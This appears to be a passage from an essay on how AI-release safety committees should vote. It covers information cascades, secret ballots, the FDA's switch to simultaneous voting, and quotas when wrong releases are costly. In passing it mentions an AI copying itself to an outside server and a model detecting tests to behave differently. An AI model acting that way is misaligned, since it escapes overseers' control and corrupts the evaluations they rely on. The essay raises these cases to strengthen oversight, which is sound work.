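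Some evidence suggests that the dismissals frightened people, though it comes from the dismissed researchers. Korbak said that former colleagues had told them they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. The three made a similar point in an open letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and others, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff showing how widespread the fear is.

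If some staff are afraid to oppose a release, a show of hands at OpenAI would now understate the opposition, even if the dismissals were justified. An observer couldn't correct for this without knowing how many people had changed their votes.

### What a secret ballot can fix

A secret ballot protects people who would vote differently if their manager were watching. The five members in the earlier example each recognise 75% of unsafe systems when they vote as they think best. If fear turns one in three of their votes to hold into votes to release, their majority stops 50% of unsafe systems. A secret ballot they trusted would bring that back to 90%. If their shares cause the same change in votes, a secret ballot leaves the figure at 50%, because the members still have a financial interest in release.

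A secret ballot also doesn't undo influence that came before the vote. The Colorado participants' final opinions had moved towards the extremes even though they gave them anonymously. At Thiokol, a secret ballot among the four managers might have freed Lund to vote as an engineer, but Boisjoly and Thompson would still have had no vote.

Secrecy is also hard in a small committee. A unanimous result reveals how everyone voted, and after a 4–1 vote, members can often tell from the earlier discussion who dissented. Larger bodies can hide individual votes better, provided the staff believe the company can't trace them.

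A secret ballot protects only the vote. Balesni, Korbak and Wang did most of their safety work by arguing with colleagues, circulating proposals and dealing with outside researchers, and they had to do all of this under their own names. If staff stop doing these things, committee members may vote in secret without having heard the argument that would have changed their minds.

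## How do early votes sway later ones?

Early votes can lead later voters to disregard what they know, even if nobody is afraid, self-interested or in awe of a leader. Each vote is evidence of what the voter knew. After two matching votes, that evidence may outweigh the next person's own, so that person sensibly votes the same way, and so does everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade. A committee that votes in turn can therefore reach a unanimous decision based on only two people's judgment.

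### A roll call, voter by voter

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. People take turns, in a fixed order, choosing between two options. Each has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees. They also see the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Each person wants their own choice to be right, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

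For example, a safety committee might vote this way on whether to release a model. Both options start out equally likely to be better, and each member's signal is independently right with probability 0.7.

The first member has only their own signal and votes with it, so everyone can infer what it was. If the second member's signal agrees with that vote, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second member tosses a coin.

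After these two votes, there are three possibilities:

- **Both are right**, with probability 0.595. Either both signals were right (0.49), or only the first was and the coin landed the right way (0.105).
- **Both are wrong**, with probability 0.195, by the same reasoning (0.09 + 0.105).
- **They differ**, with probability 0.21. The two signals must have been opposite, so the third member is in the same position as the first.

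If the first two members vote for release, the third will too, whatever their own signal. Two votes for release are about 3.05 times as likely if release is the better option as if holding is (0.595/0.195). A signal for holding is only 2.33 times as likely if holding is better as if release is (0.7/0.3), so a third member who receives one should still put the chance that release is better at 57%.

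The fourth member knows that the third would have voted for release in any case, so learns nothing from the third vote. The fourth member therefore has the same two informative votes to go on as the third did and makes the same decision, as does everyone who follows.

If the first two votes differ, the next pair has the same chances of starting a cascade. The probability that no cascade has begun falls to 4.4% after four votes and below 1% after six. In the long run, 75.3% of sequences settle on the better option and 24.7% on the worse one. The table compares this with a simple majority vote in which all members vote at the same time, each following their own signal.

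| Members | Right when voting in turn | Right when voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 75.1% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 75.3% | 90.1% |
| 101 | 75.3% | above 99.9% |

Together, the 101 members have enough evidence to be almost certain of the right answer, but when they vote in turn they do little better than one member alone. The outcome also depends on the order in which their signals happen to come. If the first four are release, release, hold, hold, the committee releases the model, but it would hold the model if the same four came in reverse.

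Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year, with an example in which a single choice sways everyone after it. A hundred people are choosing between two restaurants, A and B, and all start out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine then get a signal favouring B, and one gets a signal favouring A. If that one person goes first and picks A, the second person's signal cancels the first's, and the slight initial preference leads the second person to pick A too. Later people learn nothing from the second choice, because the second person would have picked A with either signal, so all hundred end up at A.

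The same problem would arise if a committee leaned slightly towards release because most earlier models had turned out fine. One vote for release could start a cascade, but it would take two votes to start one towards holding.

### What a unanimous roll call is worth

If nine independent members, each with a competence of 0.7, voted 9–0, they would be right with probability above 0.999. If they voted in turn, a 9–0 result would be right with probability 0.753, because it would show only that the first two members agreed. It would be worth about 1.3 independent votes rather than two, because the second member may have tossed a coin.

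The margin is almost useless here for judging whether the majority is right. Results of 8–1, 7–2 and 6–3 are also right with probability 0.753, because in each case one or more opening pairs of votes cancelled out and a cascade produced the rest. Even a 5–4 result is right with probability 0.7. An outsider who applied the earlier margin formula to a roll call would greatly overestimate the chance that a lopsided result is right.

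These odds depend on what people do when their evidence is balanced. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), uses a version in which such people follow their own signal. In that version, a cascade is right 84.5% of the time at the same signal quality, and a unanimous roll call is worth two independent votes. Both figures are improvements, but neither is higher with 101 members than with three.

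Some of the cascade model's other assumptions matter more. According to the survey, cascades need not lock a group into error if people sometimes receive extremely strong signals. A committee member who had caught the AI copying itself to an outside server would vote against release no matter how many earlier members had voted for it. Cascades also depend on people having only a few options. If each member instead stated a probability that the AI was unsafe, even a small difference in evidence would change the answer, and later members could work out what earlier ones knew.

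Adding one more option is less reliable. According to the survey, an attractive middle option can sometimes start a cascade sooner, because people settle on it before they have used their own information. A proposal to release a model with restrictions could have that effect.

### Why new evidence can break a cascade

A cascade contains so little information that modest public evidence can end it. Suppose fifty employees in a row have voted for release, and the company then publishes a test result that favours holding. As long as the test is right more than 57% of the time, the next employee will vote to hold if their own signal also favours holding. This is true even if the test is less reliable than any one employee's signal, because the fifty votes carry no more information than the two that started the cascade.

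Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public evidence would help in a sequence of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the sequence ends in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this probability to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

Public evidence released after a cascade has begun can only help, because further choices were adding no new information. But weak evidence released before the first choice can leave some people worse off, since it may make that choice reveal less about what the first person knows. So circulating a rough early test result just before a vote might do more harm than good.

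Observers can also use fragility to tell cascades from other kinds of conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people conform because they fear punishment, agreement becomes more robust as more people join. If a company's consensus survives a clearly unfavourable test result, it more likely comes from fear or shared interest than from a cascade.

A committee benefits from fragility only if it can reconsider. In the model, new people keep arriving and choosing, whereas a roll call ends. If the unfavourable result appears the next day, it can't change a vote the committee treats as final.

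The same difference affects who should vote first. In the model, if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows, and the group loses what the others know. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that the best-informed person may do better to choose last, when they can break a mistaken cascade. In a majority vote, that may be too late to change the result. For example, an expert on a five-person committee might have a signal that is right 80% of the time, while the other members' signals are right 70% of the time. If the expert votes first, the committee is right 80% of the time. If the expert votes last, it is right about 76% of the time, because the other four have usually decided the outcome already. If all five vote at once on their own signals, it is right 86% of the time.

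### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six people took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and telling the group which urn they thought it came from. Each draw pointed to the right urn two times in three, and a correct guess earned money.

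In the main version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of them were wrong. The participants had no reputation to protect and nothing to gain from agreeing, so the experiment is good evidence that people will set aside their own information simply because earlier choices seem to outweigh it.

People don't follow earlier choices as readily as the theory predicts. Across 13 cascade experiments, they tended to give their own signal too much weight. This makes the individual somewhat less accurate but helps those who choose later, because they see a choice based on new evidence. Real cascades should therefore start later and break more often than those in the model.

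A committee member differs from Anderson and Holt's participants in one important way, which is that the member's vote is only part of a joint decision. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, changed the experiment to allow for this. People again received private signals and announced their decisions in a random order, but under three different schemes of payment:

| What people earned money for | Result |
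|---|---|
| Being right themselves | Cascades, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment |
| The majority being right | Far fewer cascades |
| Mainly for agreeing with the majority | Substantial cascades |

People revealed more of their own information under the second scheme, which paid them for the majority's accuracy. This makes sense, because they benefit when later voters learn from their vote, even if that vote turns out to be wrong. The order of voting was the same under all three schemes, so voting in turn doesn't have to produce a cascade, and whether it does depends largely on what the voters want.

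### Voters who care only about the group's decision

In theory, later voters on a committee might not copy earlier ones. Dekel and Piccione (2000) show in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that if voting on one's own private information makes sense for everyone when all vote at once, it can still make sense in any order of voting.

Suppose two of five members have voted for release, and the third has a signal for holding. In the cascade model, the third member follows the first two. But if the third member cares only about the committee's decision, their vote matters only when the last two members both vote to hold. If everyone votes on their own signal, the other four members then have two signals for release and two for holding. These cancel out, so the third member should also vote on their own signal. If all five reason this way, the committee is right 83.7%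 of the time, the same as with a simultaneous vote.

Dekel and Piccione also find that when a decision requires unanimity, the order of voting has essentially no effect on which strategies are sensible. If release needs every vote, a member's vote matters only when all the others support release, so the member can reason from that assumption before hearing any of them.

This is a good objection to applying the 1992 model directly to committees, but it shows only that members need not herd. Each member's reasoning depends on what they expect the others to do. If the third member expects the last two to follow the first two, a vote to hold can't change the outcome, so the member loses nothing by voting with them. Herding can then sustain itself even among people who care only about the right decision.

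Members may want to vote for the winner as well as wanting the better option to win. Steven Callander assumed both motives in a 2007 paper on bandwagons in sequential voting. Under that assumption, bandwagons can form because an early lead shows which side is likely to win as well as which is likely to be right.

Even a weak desire to be on the winning side can change a vote. If the third member in the example votes to hold, the committee's chance of being right rises from 70% to 78.4%, but the member has a 79% chance of being on the losing side. A vote for release settles the matter and guarantees them a place on the winning side. They will vote for release if they value being on the winning side more than about a tenth as much as they value the committee being right. The temptation is stronger in larger committees, because a single vote is less likely to decide the result.

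A laboratory study of juries, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, found that the order of voting mattered in practice under both majority and unanimity rules. Jurors who voted in turn took the early public votes into account and were generally more likely to vote guilty than jurors who all voted at the same time. The only wrong convictions came from juries that voted in turn, though such convictions were extremely rare.

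Even so, voting in turn gave more correct verdicts overall, because juries that voted simultaneously acquitted too many guilty defendants. Early votes can evidently help when they correct a general reluctance to choose one of the options. A safety committee reluctant to hold models back might likewise benefit from hearing early votes to hold. But if the first votes were for release, they would reinforce that reluctance.

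### Roll calls, chats and lists of signatures

In a safety committee's roll call, later members learn how each earlier member voted, and in which order, but not why. The simplest remedy is for members to write down their votes and reveal them together, as expert committees at the US Food and Drug Administration now do electronically. Members can then read out what they wrote if the committee wants a roll call for the record. Changing who votes first between meetings would spread the influence among members, but each decision would still depend on the first few votes.

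A chat before the vote can undo the benefit of a simultaneous ballot. Suppose two of nine committee members post their opinions in turn, then all nine vote in secret, and the two who posted vote as they said they would. If both posts favoured release, each of the other seven has the same reason to follow them as the third member in a roll call has to follow the first two. In the cascade model, a committee that votes this way is right about 78% of the time, compared with 90% if nobody posts.

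Posting evidence has a very different effect from posting a choice. "I'm for release" or a thumbs-up shows only a choice, while "I ran the test twice, and it failed once" gives others evidence to weigh against their own. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasts these two situations. If people see all the earlier evidence, it keeps accumulating, and a long enough sequence of people almost surely reaches the right answer. A company could therefore ask staff to post test results and arguments before a vote but keep their conclusions to themselves, though some conclusions would be easy to guess.

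A chat is also harder to interpret than a roll call, because it has no fixed order and nobody has to speak. Ten messages in favour of release might come from the ten people who know most about the model or the ten who reply fastest. A reader can't tell whether the silent members disagree, have no opinion or haven't opened the chat.

This problem is worse with a public list of signatures, which shows only the people who acted. Forty names on a letter calling for a delay suggest strong support if fifty employees have read it and very little if 2,000 have, but later readers seldom know how many have. The number of names also rarely falls, so a letter can appear to be gaining support while most new readers decline to sign.

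Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck created a similar situation in the laboratory in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Participants decided in turn whether to invest, without knowing their place in the order. Each had a private signal and could see how many people before them had invested, but not how many had declined. In theory, cascades of not investing shouldn't occur under these conditions, because a low count might just mean few people have had their turn. They occurred anyway, with participants declining to invest despite favourable signals.

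If employees react the same way, a short list of names could put off people who have good reason to sign, and the letter would then understate how many employees are worried. Organisers can reduce this effect by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once, along with the number of people they asked.

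## What happened when the US drug regulator changed how its experts vote?

In 2007, expert committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) switched from voting in turn to voting all at once. Unanimous votes became much rarer, discussions became more varied, and fewer of the drugs the committees recommended went on to need new safety warnings. The new procedure probably caused much of the drop in unanimity. Its effect on safety is far less certain, because the FDA changed other rules at about the same time.

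### Why drug committees are a useful comparison

The FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice when it finds a new drug or medical device hard to judge. Members read briefing documents from the FDA and the product's maker, hear both present their analyses, and question them. They then discuss the product and vote yes or no on questions such as whether it is safe or whether the FDA should approve it.

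An AI release committee faces a choice similar to that of an FDA advisory committee. In both cases, the product could do great good or serious harm, the developer supplies most of the evidence, and members can err by backing a harmful product or rejecting a beneficial one. The FDA committee's vote is not binding, and neither is the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But the FDA follows about 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou in *Management Science*.

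Drug committees are also much easier to study. The FDA publishes a full transcript of each meeting, including each member's vote, and some of the harm done by approved drugs becomes known later.

### From speaking in turn to voting at once

Under the old procedure, members announced their votes one at a time around the table, often giving a reason. In 1999 a committee voted this way on Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker, Merck, withdrew in 2004. The member the chair called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

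Transcripts occasionally show a member following the others. At a 2003 meeting on a lung drug called Ariflo, all twelve members voted yes. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) quotes one of them, who thought everyone should be answering no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

A colleague's vote can also change someone's mind for a good reason. At a 2005 meeting on another lung drug, formoterol, a member switched from no to yes because others had already put on record the caveat that had prompted the no. Urfalino and Costa argue that committees should want members to share their reasons but reach their own judgments, and voting aloud one after another mixes the two.

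The FDA was worried that when committee members vote one after another, early votes could sway later ones. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) cites work by Banerjee and Callander on this kind of influence and recommends simultaneous voting. Committees had already switched to it at the end of July 2007, at first often by raising hands together and later by pressing buttons. Members still state their votes publicly afterwards and can explain them. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wants the public to know which expert holds which opinion.

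### About one changed vote per question

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) is the largest analysis of individual votes, covering 10,466 votes cast between 1996 and 2014 on 813 questions about drugs. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and 29% when members voted at the same time.

Agreement doesn't prove that anyone copied. If a drug is obviously good, thirteen experts will vote for it whether or not they can hear one another. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model of how members decide. In the model, all members start with the same belief about how likely it is that yes is correct, and each then receives a private signal. A member votes yes if the belief and the signal together meet that member's standard of proof. Under sequential voting, some members also take earlier votes into account. A herd vote is one that would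 have gone the other way if the member had ignored them.

The simultaneous votes cast after 2007 provide a baseline for measuring herding. Members voting simultaneously can't copy each other, but their votes still tend to agree because they are judging the same evidence. If votes are more strongly linked when members vote in turn, and the link depends on the voting order, the model counts the excess as herding. A simpler comparison also suggests herding. Members matched the vote just before theirs about six percentage points more often under the old procedure, after adjustment for the type of question and voter.

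Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of sequential votes were such herd votes, because earlier votes often supported what the member already thought or were too weak to outweigh it. The average question had about 13 votes, so roughly one vote per question changed.

A little herding can produce many more unanimous votes, because changing one vote is enough to turn 12–1 into 13–0. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of questions where members start 80% confident that the answer is yes, herding raises the share of unanimous results from 28.5% to 42.6%.

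### What the model implies about accuracy

Newham and Midjord also simulated how often committees of up to 20 members would reach the correct assessment. Accuracy rises with committee size under both sequential and simultaneous voting, though each extra member adds less. Simultaneous voting is more accurate, especially if members have poor private information or treat every earlier vote as independent when some may be copies. Newham and Midjord attribute the advantage to rare runs of wrong votes under sequential voting. These runs reduce accuracy less than in the cascade model because about half the members ignore earlier votes and keep adding their own information.

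These simulations show how well each procedure combines members' opinions, but not how often FDA committees are right about drugs. The model doesn't use data on what happened to the drugs later. Its estimate that a member's private signal points the wrong way 20% of the time is based largely on how much members agree. If a flawed clinical trial misled most of a committee in the same direction, this method would count their agreement as a sign of good information. The simulations therefore leave out the limit that shared evidence puts on any committee's accuracy.

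### Members began to discuss more

Chan and Markou studied what members said before they voted. Their sample covers 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016, in which members voted on 1,091 questions. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences in the products, the questions and the committees' membership.

Discussion also became more varied after the switch. Chan and Markou measured this with software that places words in a space of 100 dimensions, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread. The spread (variance) grew by about 3% per dimension on average. The measure is crude, because an off-topic remark could widen the spread as much as a question about an overlooked side effect.

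After the switch to simultaneous voting, the share of questions that members addressed by name to another voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. Chan and Markou's explanation is that members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting can stay quiet during the discussion. When everyone votes at once, the discussion is their last chance to find out what the others know.

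### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Committees often need such an incentive, because groups are bad at bringing out what only one member knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with a design now called a hidden profile. Groups of students chose among imaginary candidates for student president. In some groups, the researchers gave each student only part of the information, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the full information would show. These groups could have found the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but most did not.

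Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose all five members of a release committee know the same three facts in favour of release, and each also knows one fact in favour of holding the model that the others don't know. All eight facts are equally important. Each member sees three reasons to release and one to hold, so all five favour release, although together they know five reasons to hold and only three to release.

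If each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all five know will come up with probability 0.83 (1 − 0.7⁵), and one that only a single member knows with probability 0.3. On average, the discussion will include 2.5 reasons to release and 1.5 reasons to hold. Afterwards, a typical member will know three reasons to release and 2.2 to hold, and will probably still vote for release.

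If members encourage one another to share what they know, so that each fact comes up with probability 0.6, a typical member will end up with 3.4 reasons to hold and three to release, so better discussion can reverse the decision. If they voted simultaneously without discussion, they would choose the wrong option 5–0, even though nobody copied anyone.

People also have social reasons to discuss what others already know. Chan and Markou cite research finding that members who repeat shared information tend to be rated as more competent, while raising something unfamiliar takes effort and risks a bad impression. In their own data, discussion was more varied when members came from a wider range of professions and when they had served together more often.

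### Less copying or better discussion?

Newham and Midjord attribute the extra unanimity before 2007 to herding, while Chan and Markou attribute much of it to narrow discussion. Chan and Markou estimate that greater variety in discussion explains about 52% of the fall in unanimity. Once they control for this variety, the effect of the new procedure is no longer statistically significant.

That is weaker evidence against herding than it sounds. Measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds of a unanimous vote, the whole effect is −0.53 and the remainder is −0.25. But the 95% confidence interval for the remainder runs from about −0.70 to +0.20, so herding could account for none of the change or a large part of it.

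Newham and Midjord's estimate has the opposite weakness, because their model has no discussion stage. If members knew more about one another's doubts after 2007, they would have agreed less often even if they copied one another just as much. Simultaneous votes would then be the wrong baseline, and the estimated effect of ending herding would include some of the effect of better discussion.

It is also unclear whether the voting procedure caused the improvement in discussion. The FDA's 2008 guidance also told chairs to encourage a robust discussion and to ask for all members' views before any vote. Chairs who followed that advice would have produced more varied discussion under any voting procedure. A committee can adopt both practices without knowing which one helped more, but a company that copied only the electronic voting buttons might not see the same improvement.

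### Does discussion make the vote more accurate?

Discussion probably helps these committees. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to model how members learn from questioning the FDA's staff and the company's representatives. When they simulated committees with half as much time for questions, or none, the recommendations generally became much less accurate.

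Their model treats everything members learn as public, so it measures the value of questioning the people who present the evidence but doesn't test whether members uncover one another's private knowledge. As in Newham and Midjord's work, accuracy is estimated from the model, not by counting drugs that later proved safe or unsafe.

Canen and Iaryczower also estimated that seven of the fifteen committees had a more than 80% chance of making a correct recommendation, while four had a less than 50% chance. Those four were very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. This imbalance came almost entirely from how members weighed the two kinds of error rather than from the quality of their information, so more discussion would not necessarily fix it.

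Discussion can also do harm, as when it moved members of the like-minded groups in Colorado further towards the extremes. Drug committees have some protection against this because they often include consumer and patient representatives as well as doctors and statisticians, and the FDA's staff can challenge the company's account in front of them. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that most of the committees behave as if discussion can end only when every member is ready to stop, which makes it hard to silence a dissenter.

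### The effect of where people sit

Simultaneous voting does not change the order in which panel members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of the FDA panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005, found that members who spoke later were more likely to vote in the minority. This was true whether members voted in turn or all at the same time.

If panel members simply copied those who spoke before them, the reverse would happen, and late speakers would join the majority. The first speakers may frame the discussion and win over enough colleagues to form a majority, leaving later speakers with different concerns in the minority. Or the seating plan may have put people with unusual views at the end. The study also covers only meetings with a dissenting minority, so it omits any in which the whole panel went along with the majority.

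A release committee can guard against any effect of speaking order with little effort, by changing who speaks first or by collecting written concerns before anyone speaks. The study did not test either method.

### Were the later recommendations better?

Chan and Markou checked what happened to the new drugs that committees evaluated. They counted a recommendation as an error if the drug later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, or if the FDA later added or strengthened a boxed warning, its most serious safety label.

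| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that committees recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Approved drugs that later left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning on a drug approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger warning on a drug approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The last three rows cover only drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. All three rates fell, but not because committees turned down more drugs.

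However, harms from newer drugs have had less time to appear. Chan and Markou accounted for this with a model that compares the rate of bad outcomes among drugs that have been on the market for the same length of time. In this model, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant. The estimated rate of withdrawals was about 75% lower after the switch, but there were only eleven withdrawals, so the difference could be due to chance. The estimated rate of strengthened warnings was nearly five times as high, which could also be due to chance.

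Even the significant result is hard to credit to voting alone because the estimated drop is so large, with the rate of new boxed warnings about 94% lower after 2007. A more likely explanation for part of the drop is that the FDA began to issue more warnings at approval. Chan and Markou found that 39% of the drugs approved in the earlier period carried a boxed warning from the start, compared with 53% in the later one. If the riskiest drugs already had warnings, fewer of the rest would need one later. Chan and Markou suggest that better committee discussions may have prompted those early warnings, but the FDA may also have issued them because it had become more careful after the Vioxx scandal.

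All the committees officially switched at the same time, so there is no comparison group that kept the old procedure. The FDA was also revising its rules on members' conflicts of interest that autumn, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (2007). Urfalino and Costa add that the agency lowered the limit on each member's financial ties and restricted the number of exemptions.

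Chan and Markou tried to rule out such explanations. They adjusted for members' conflicts of interest, compared meetings with the same chair, and looked at committees in which three-quarters of the members had served both before and after the change. They repeated the analysis using only the three years before and the three years after the change. They report that their findings held. These checks make it more likely that the new procedure changed votes and discussions, but eleven withdrawals are too few to learn much about safety from a narrower comparison.

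The figures also don't measure how often committees wrongly delayed a drug, because a drug that a committee opposes rarely reaches the market. A later warning doesn't prove that approval was wrong, since a drug with a serious side effect may still do far more good than harm. In that case the committee picked the better option but misjudged the risk.

### What carries over to AI releases

Simultaneous voting is worth copying despite these doubts. It takes almost no effort, and at the FDA both the votes and the discussions suggest that members relied less on one another's conclusions. The gain might be larger inside a company. Chan and Markou point out that disagreeing may be harder in a permanent committee, where members have to keep working together, than in one made up of visiting experts. They didn't study permanent committees, though, and their theory leaves out members who vote tactically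 to protect their position.

Newcomers may have the greatest need to vote without knowing how others voted. Newham and Midjord estimate that 55% of temporary committee members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members. An AI company that adds a biologist to its committee for a single decision should expect something similar, and would waste the biologist's knowledge if the regular members announced their votes first.

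A committee that votes on several questions in a row, such as cybersecurity, biological risk and release, should also withhold all the results until the last vote. FDA committee members see how everyone voted on one question before they vote on the next, so earlier results could influence later votes. Chan and Markou's findings still hold when they drop all the later questions.

The wording of the question also matters, especially if members would accept a release only with restrictions. In February 2005, a joint committee voted 17–15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Urfalino and Costa found that four of the 17 had attached conditions that were not in the question, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the vote would have been 13–15. An AI company could make the same mistake if it counts "yes, for vetted users only" as a vote for general release, so it should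 put the restricted release to a vote as a separate option.

Other features of the FDA's system are harder to reproduce. Its staff analyse the company's data and present their own conclusions, so committee members hear from someone who has no stake in the product. An AI company's committee may hear only from colleagues. Drug trials can mislead, but AI tests have an added problem, because a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. After approving a drug, the FDA can also order a new warning or press the company to withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the files needed to run it.

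The FDA names each voter so that the public can hold the experts to account. Urfalino and Costa argue that this makes sense when the main fear is that members share the drug industry's interests, because outsiders can compare members' votes with their financial ties. Outsiders can't make that comparison if an AI company keeps its proceedings confidential, and naming the voters then mainly shows their colleagues and managers how they voted.

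Even with data on 331 new drugs, Chan and Markou could not establish whether the new voting procedure reduced withdrawals. An AI company makes far fewer major release decisions, so it could not settle the question from its own record.

An advisory committee also has no influence on decisions it doesn't review. The FDA sent 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee but only 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. BioPharma Dive reported that Robert Califf suggested ending the votes while he was head of the agency. If an AI company's executives choose which models its committee reviews, they could sideline the committee in the same way, however well its members vote.

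## What majority should be required when a wrong release costs more than a wrong delay?

A committee should require more votes for release the more harm a wrong release does compared with a wrong delay. Suppose a wrong release does 20 times as much harm, release and delay are equally likely to be the better option before the vote, and nine independent members are each right 70% of the time. The committee should then release a system only if at least seven members vote for it. In a large group of independent voters, the difference in harm alone would barely raise the required share of votes. The possibility that members make the same mistake is a better reason to require a big majority in a large group.

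### Deriving the required margin

Releasing a system does net harm only if it is unsafe, and holding it does so only if it is safe. Release therefore has the lower expected cost when

P(safe) × cost of a wrong delay > P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release

In other words, the odds that the system is safe must exceed the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a wrong delay. By the margin formula, a vote with margin d for release multiplies the prior odds by (p/(1 − p))ᵈ, so the committee should release only if

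prior odds × (p/(1 − p))ᵈ > cost of a wrong release / cost of a wrong delay

At a competence of 0.7, a margin of three votes raises even odds to 12.7 to 1, and a margin of four is the smallest that raises them above 20 to 1, to 29.6 to 1. Nine voters always split by an odd margin, so they need a 7–2 vote.

The table shows the total loss each quota (the number of votes required for release) would cause over 1,000 decisions if half the systems were unsafe. A wrong delay counts as one unit of loss and a wrong release as 20.

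| Votes required out of nine | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 1,037 |
| 6 | 73.0% | 2.5% | 388 |
| 7 | 46.3% | 0.4% | 311 |
| 8 | 19.6% | below 0.1% | 406 |
| 9 | 4.0% | below 0.1% | 480 |

Even the best quota holds back more than half of the safe systems. Requiring unanimity leads to a loss only slightly below 500, the loss from never releasing anything.

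The prior odds matter as much as the costs. If 95% of systems are safe, the odds start at 19 to 1, and a 5–4 vote raises them to 44 to 1, so a bare majority is enough at a cost ratio of 20. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the committee would need 7–2 again. Nitzan and Paroush proved a general version of this rule in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984). They point out that unequal costs and unequal prior odds can cancel exactly, which makes simple majority the best rule.

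Some committees aren't worth consulting. If five members are each right 60% of the time, and the odds that release is the right choice start out even, a unanimous vote for release raises them to only 7.6 to 1. No result could justify release when a wrong release costs 20 times as much as a wrong delay, so the company might as well hold the system without a vote.

The rule assumes that members vote on which option the evidence favours and that the quota alone accounts for how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong delay. If members already demand extra evidence before voting for release, a high quota counts the same caution twice. Suppose nine cautious members each recognise 90% of unsafe systems but only 60% of safe ones. Each vote for release then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 6, while each vote to hold multiplies them by only four-ninths. If the system was equally likely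 to be safe or unsafe before the vote, and a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong delay, four votes out of nine would be enough for release. Before it sets the quota, a company should therefore tell members whether their own votes should reflect the greater harm of a wrong release.

### Why 52–48 is not enough

With 100 voters and the original assumptions, the same rule would accept a 52–48 vote, because its margin is also four. Under Nitzan and Paroush's formula, the required share of votes falls towards one half as the group grows, because treating a wrong release as 20 times as bad as a wrong delay adds just under two votes to half the total, whether the group has nine members or 1,001.

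Most people would rightly refuse to release a dangerous system on a 52–48 vote. Such a close result, like the 507–493 jury verdict, suggests that the voters are less competent than we assume when we use the rule.

Romeijn and Atkinson's *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* drops the assumption that the observer knows how competent the voters are. The strength of a result then depends on group size as well as List's absolute margin. If every competence between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, a 4–0 vote is right with probability 0.97, while a 52–48 vote, with the same margin, is right with probability 0.65. A cost ratio of 20 requires at least a 0.952 probability that the system is safe, so 4–0 would still be enough, but a group of 100 would need 59–41.

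Shared error raises the quota further. Suppose the earlier committee, whose report is good in 85% of cases and misleading in the rest, has 100 members. About 80 will vote to release a safe system after a good report, and about 70 will vote to release an unsafe system after a misleading one. A 70–30 vote for release is more typical of a misled group than of a well-informed one, so at even prior odds the probability that the system is safe is only 25%. With a cost ratio of 20, the group should require 78 votes.

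In a much larger group, the required share would settle at about 75% and would hardly depend on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong delay. Shared error can therefore raise the quota by a quarter of the whole group, whereas the difference in harm between the two mistakes adds a couple of votes.

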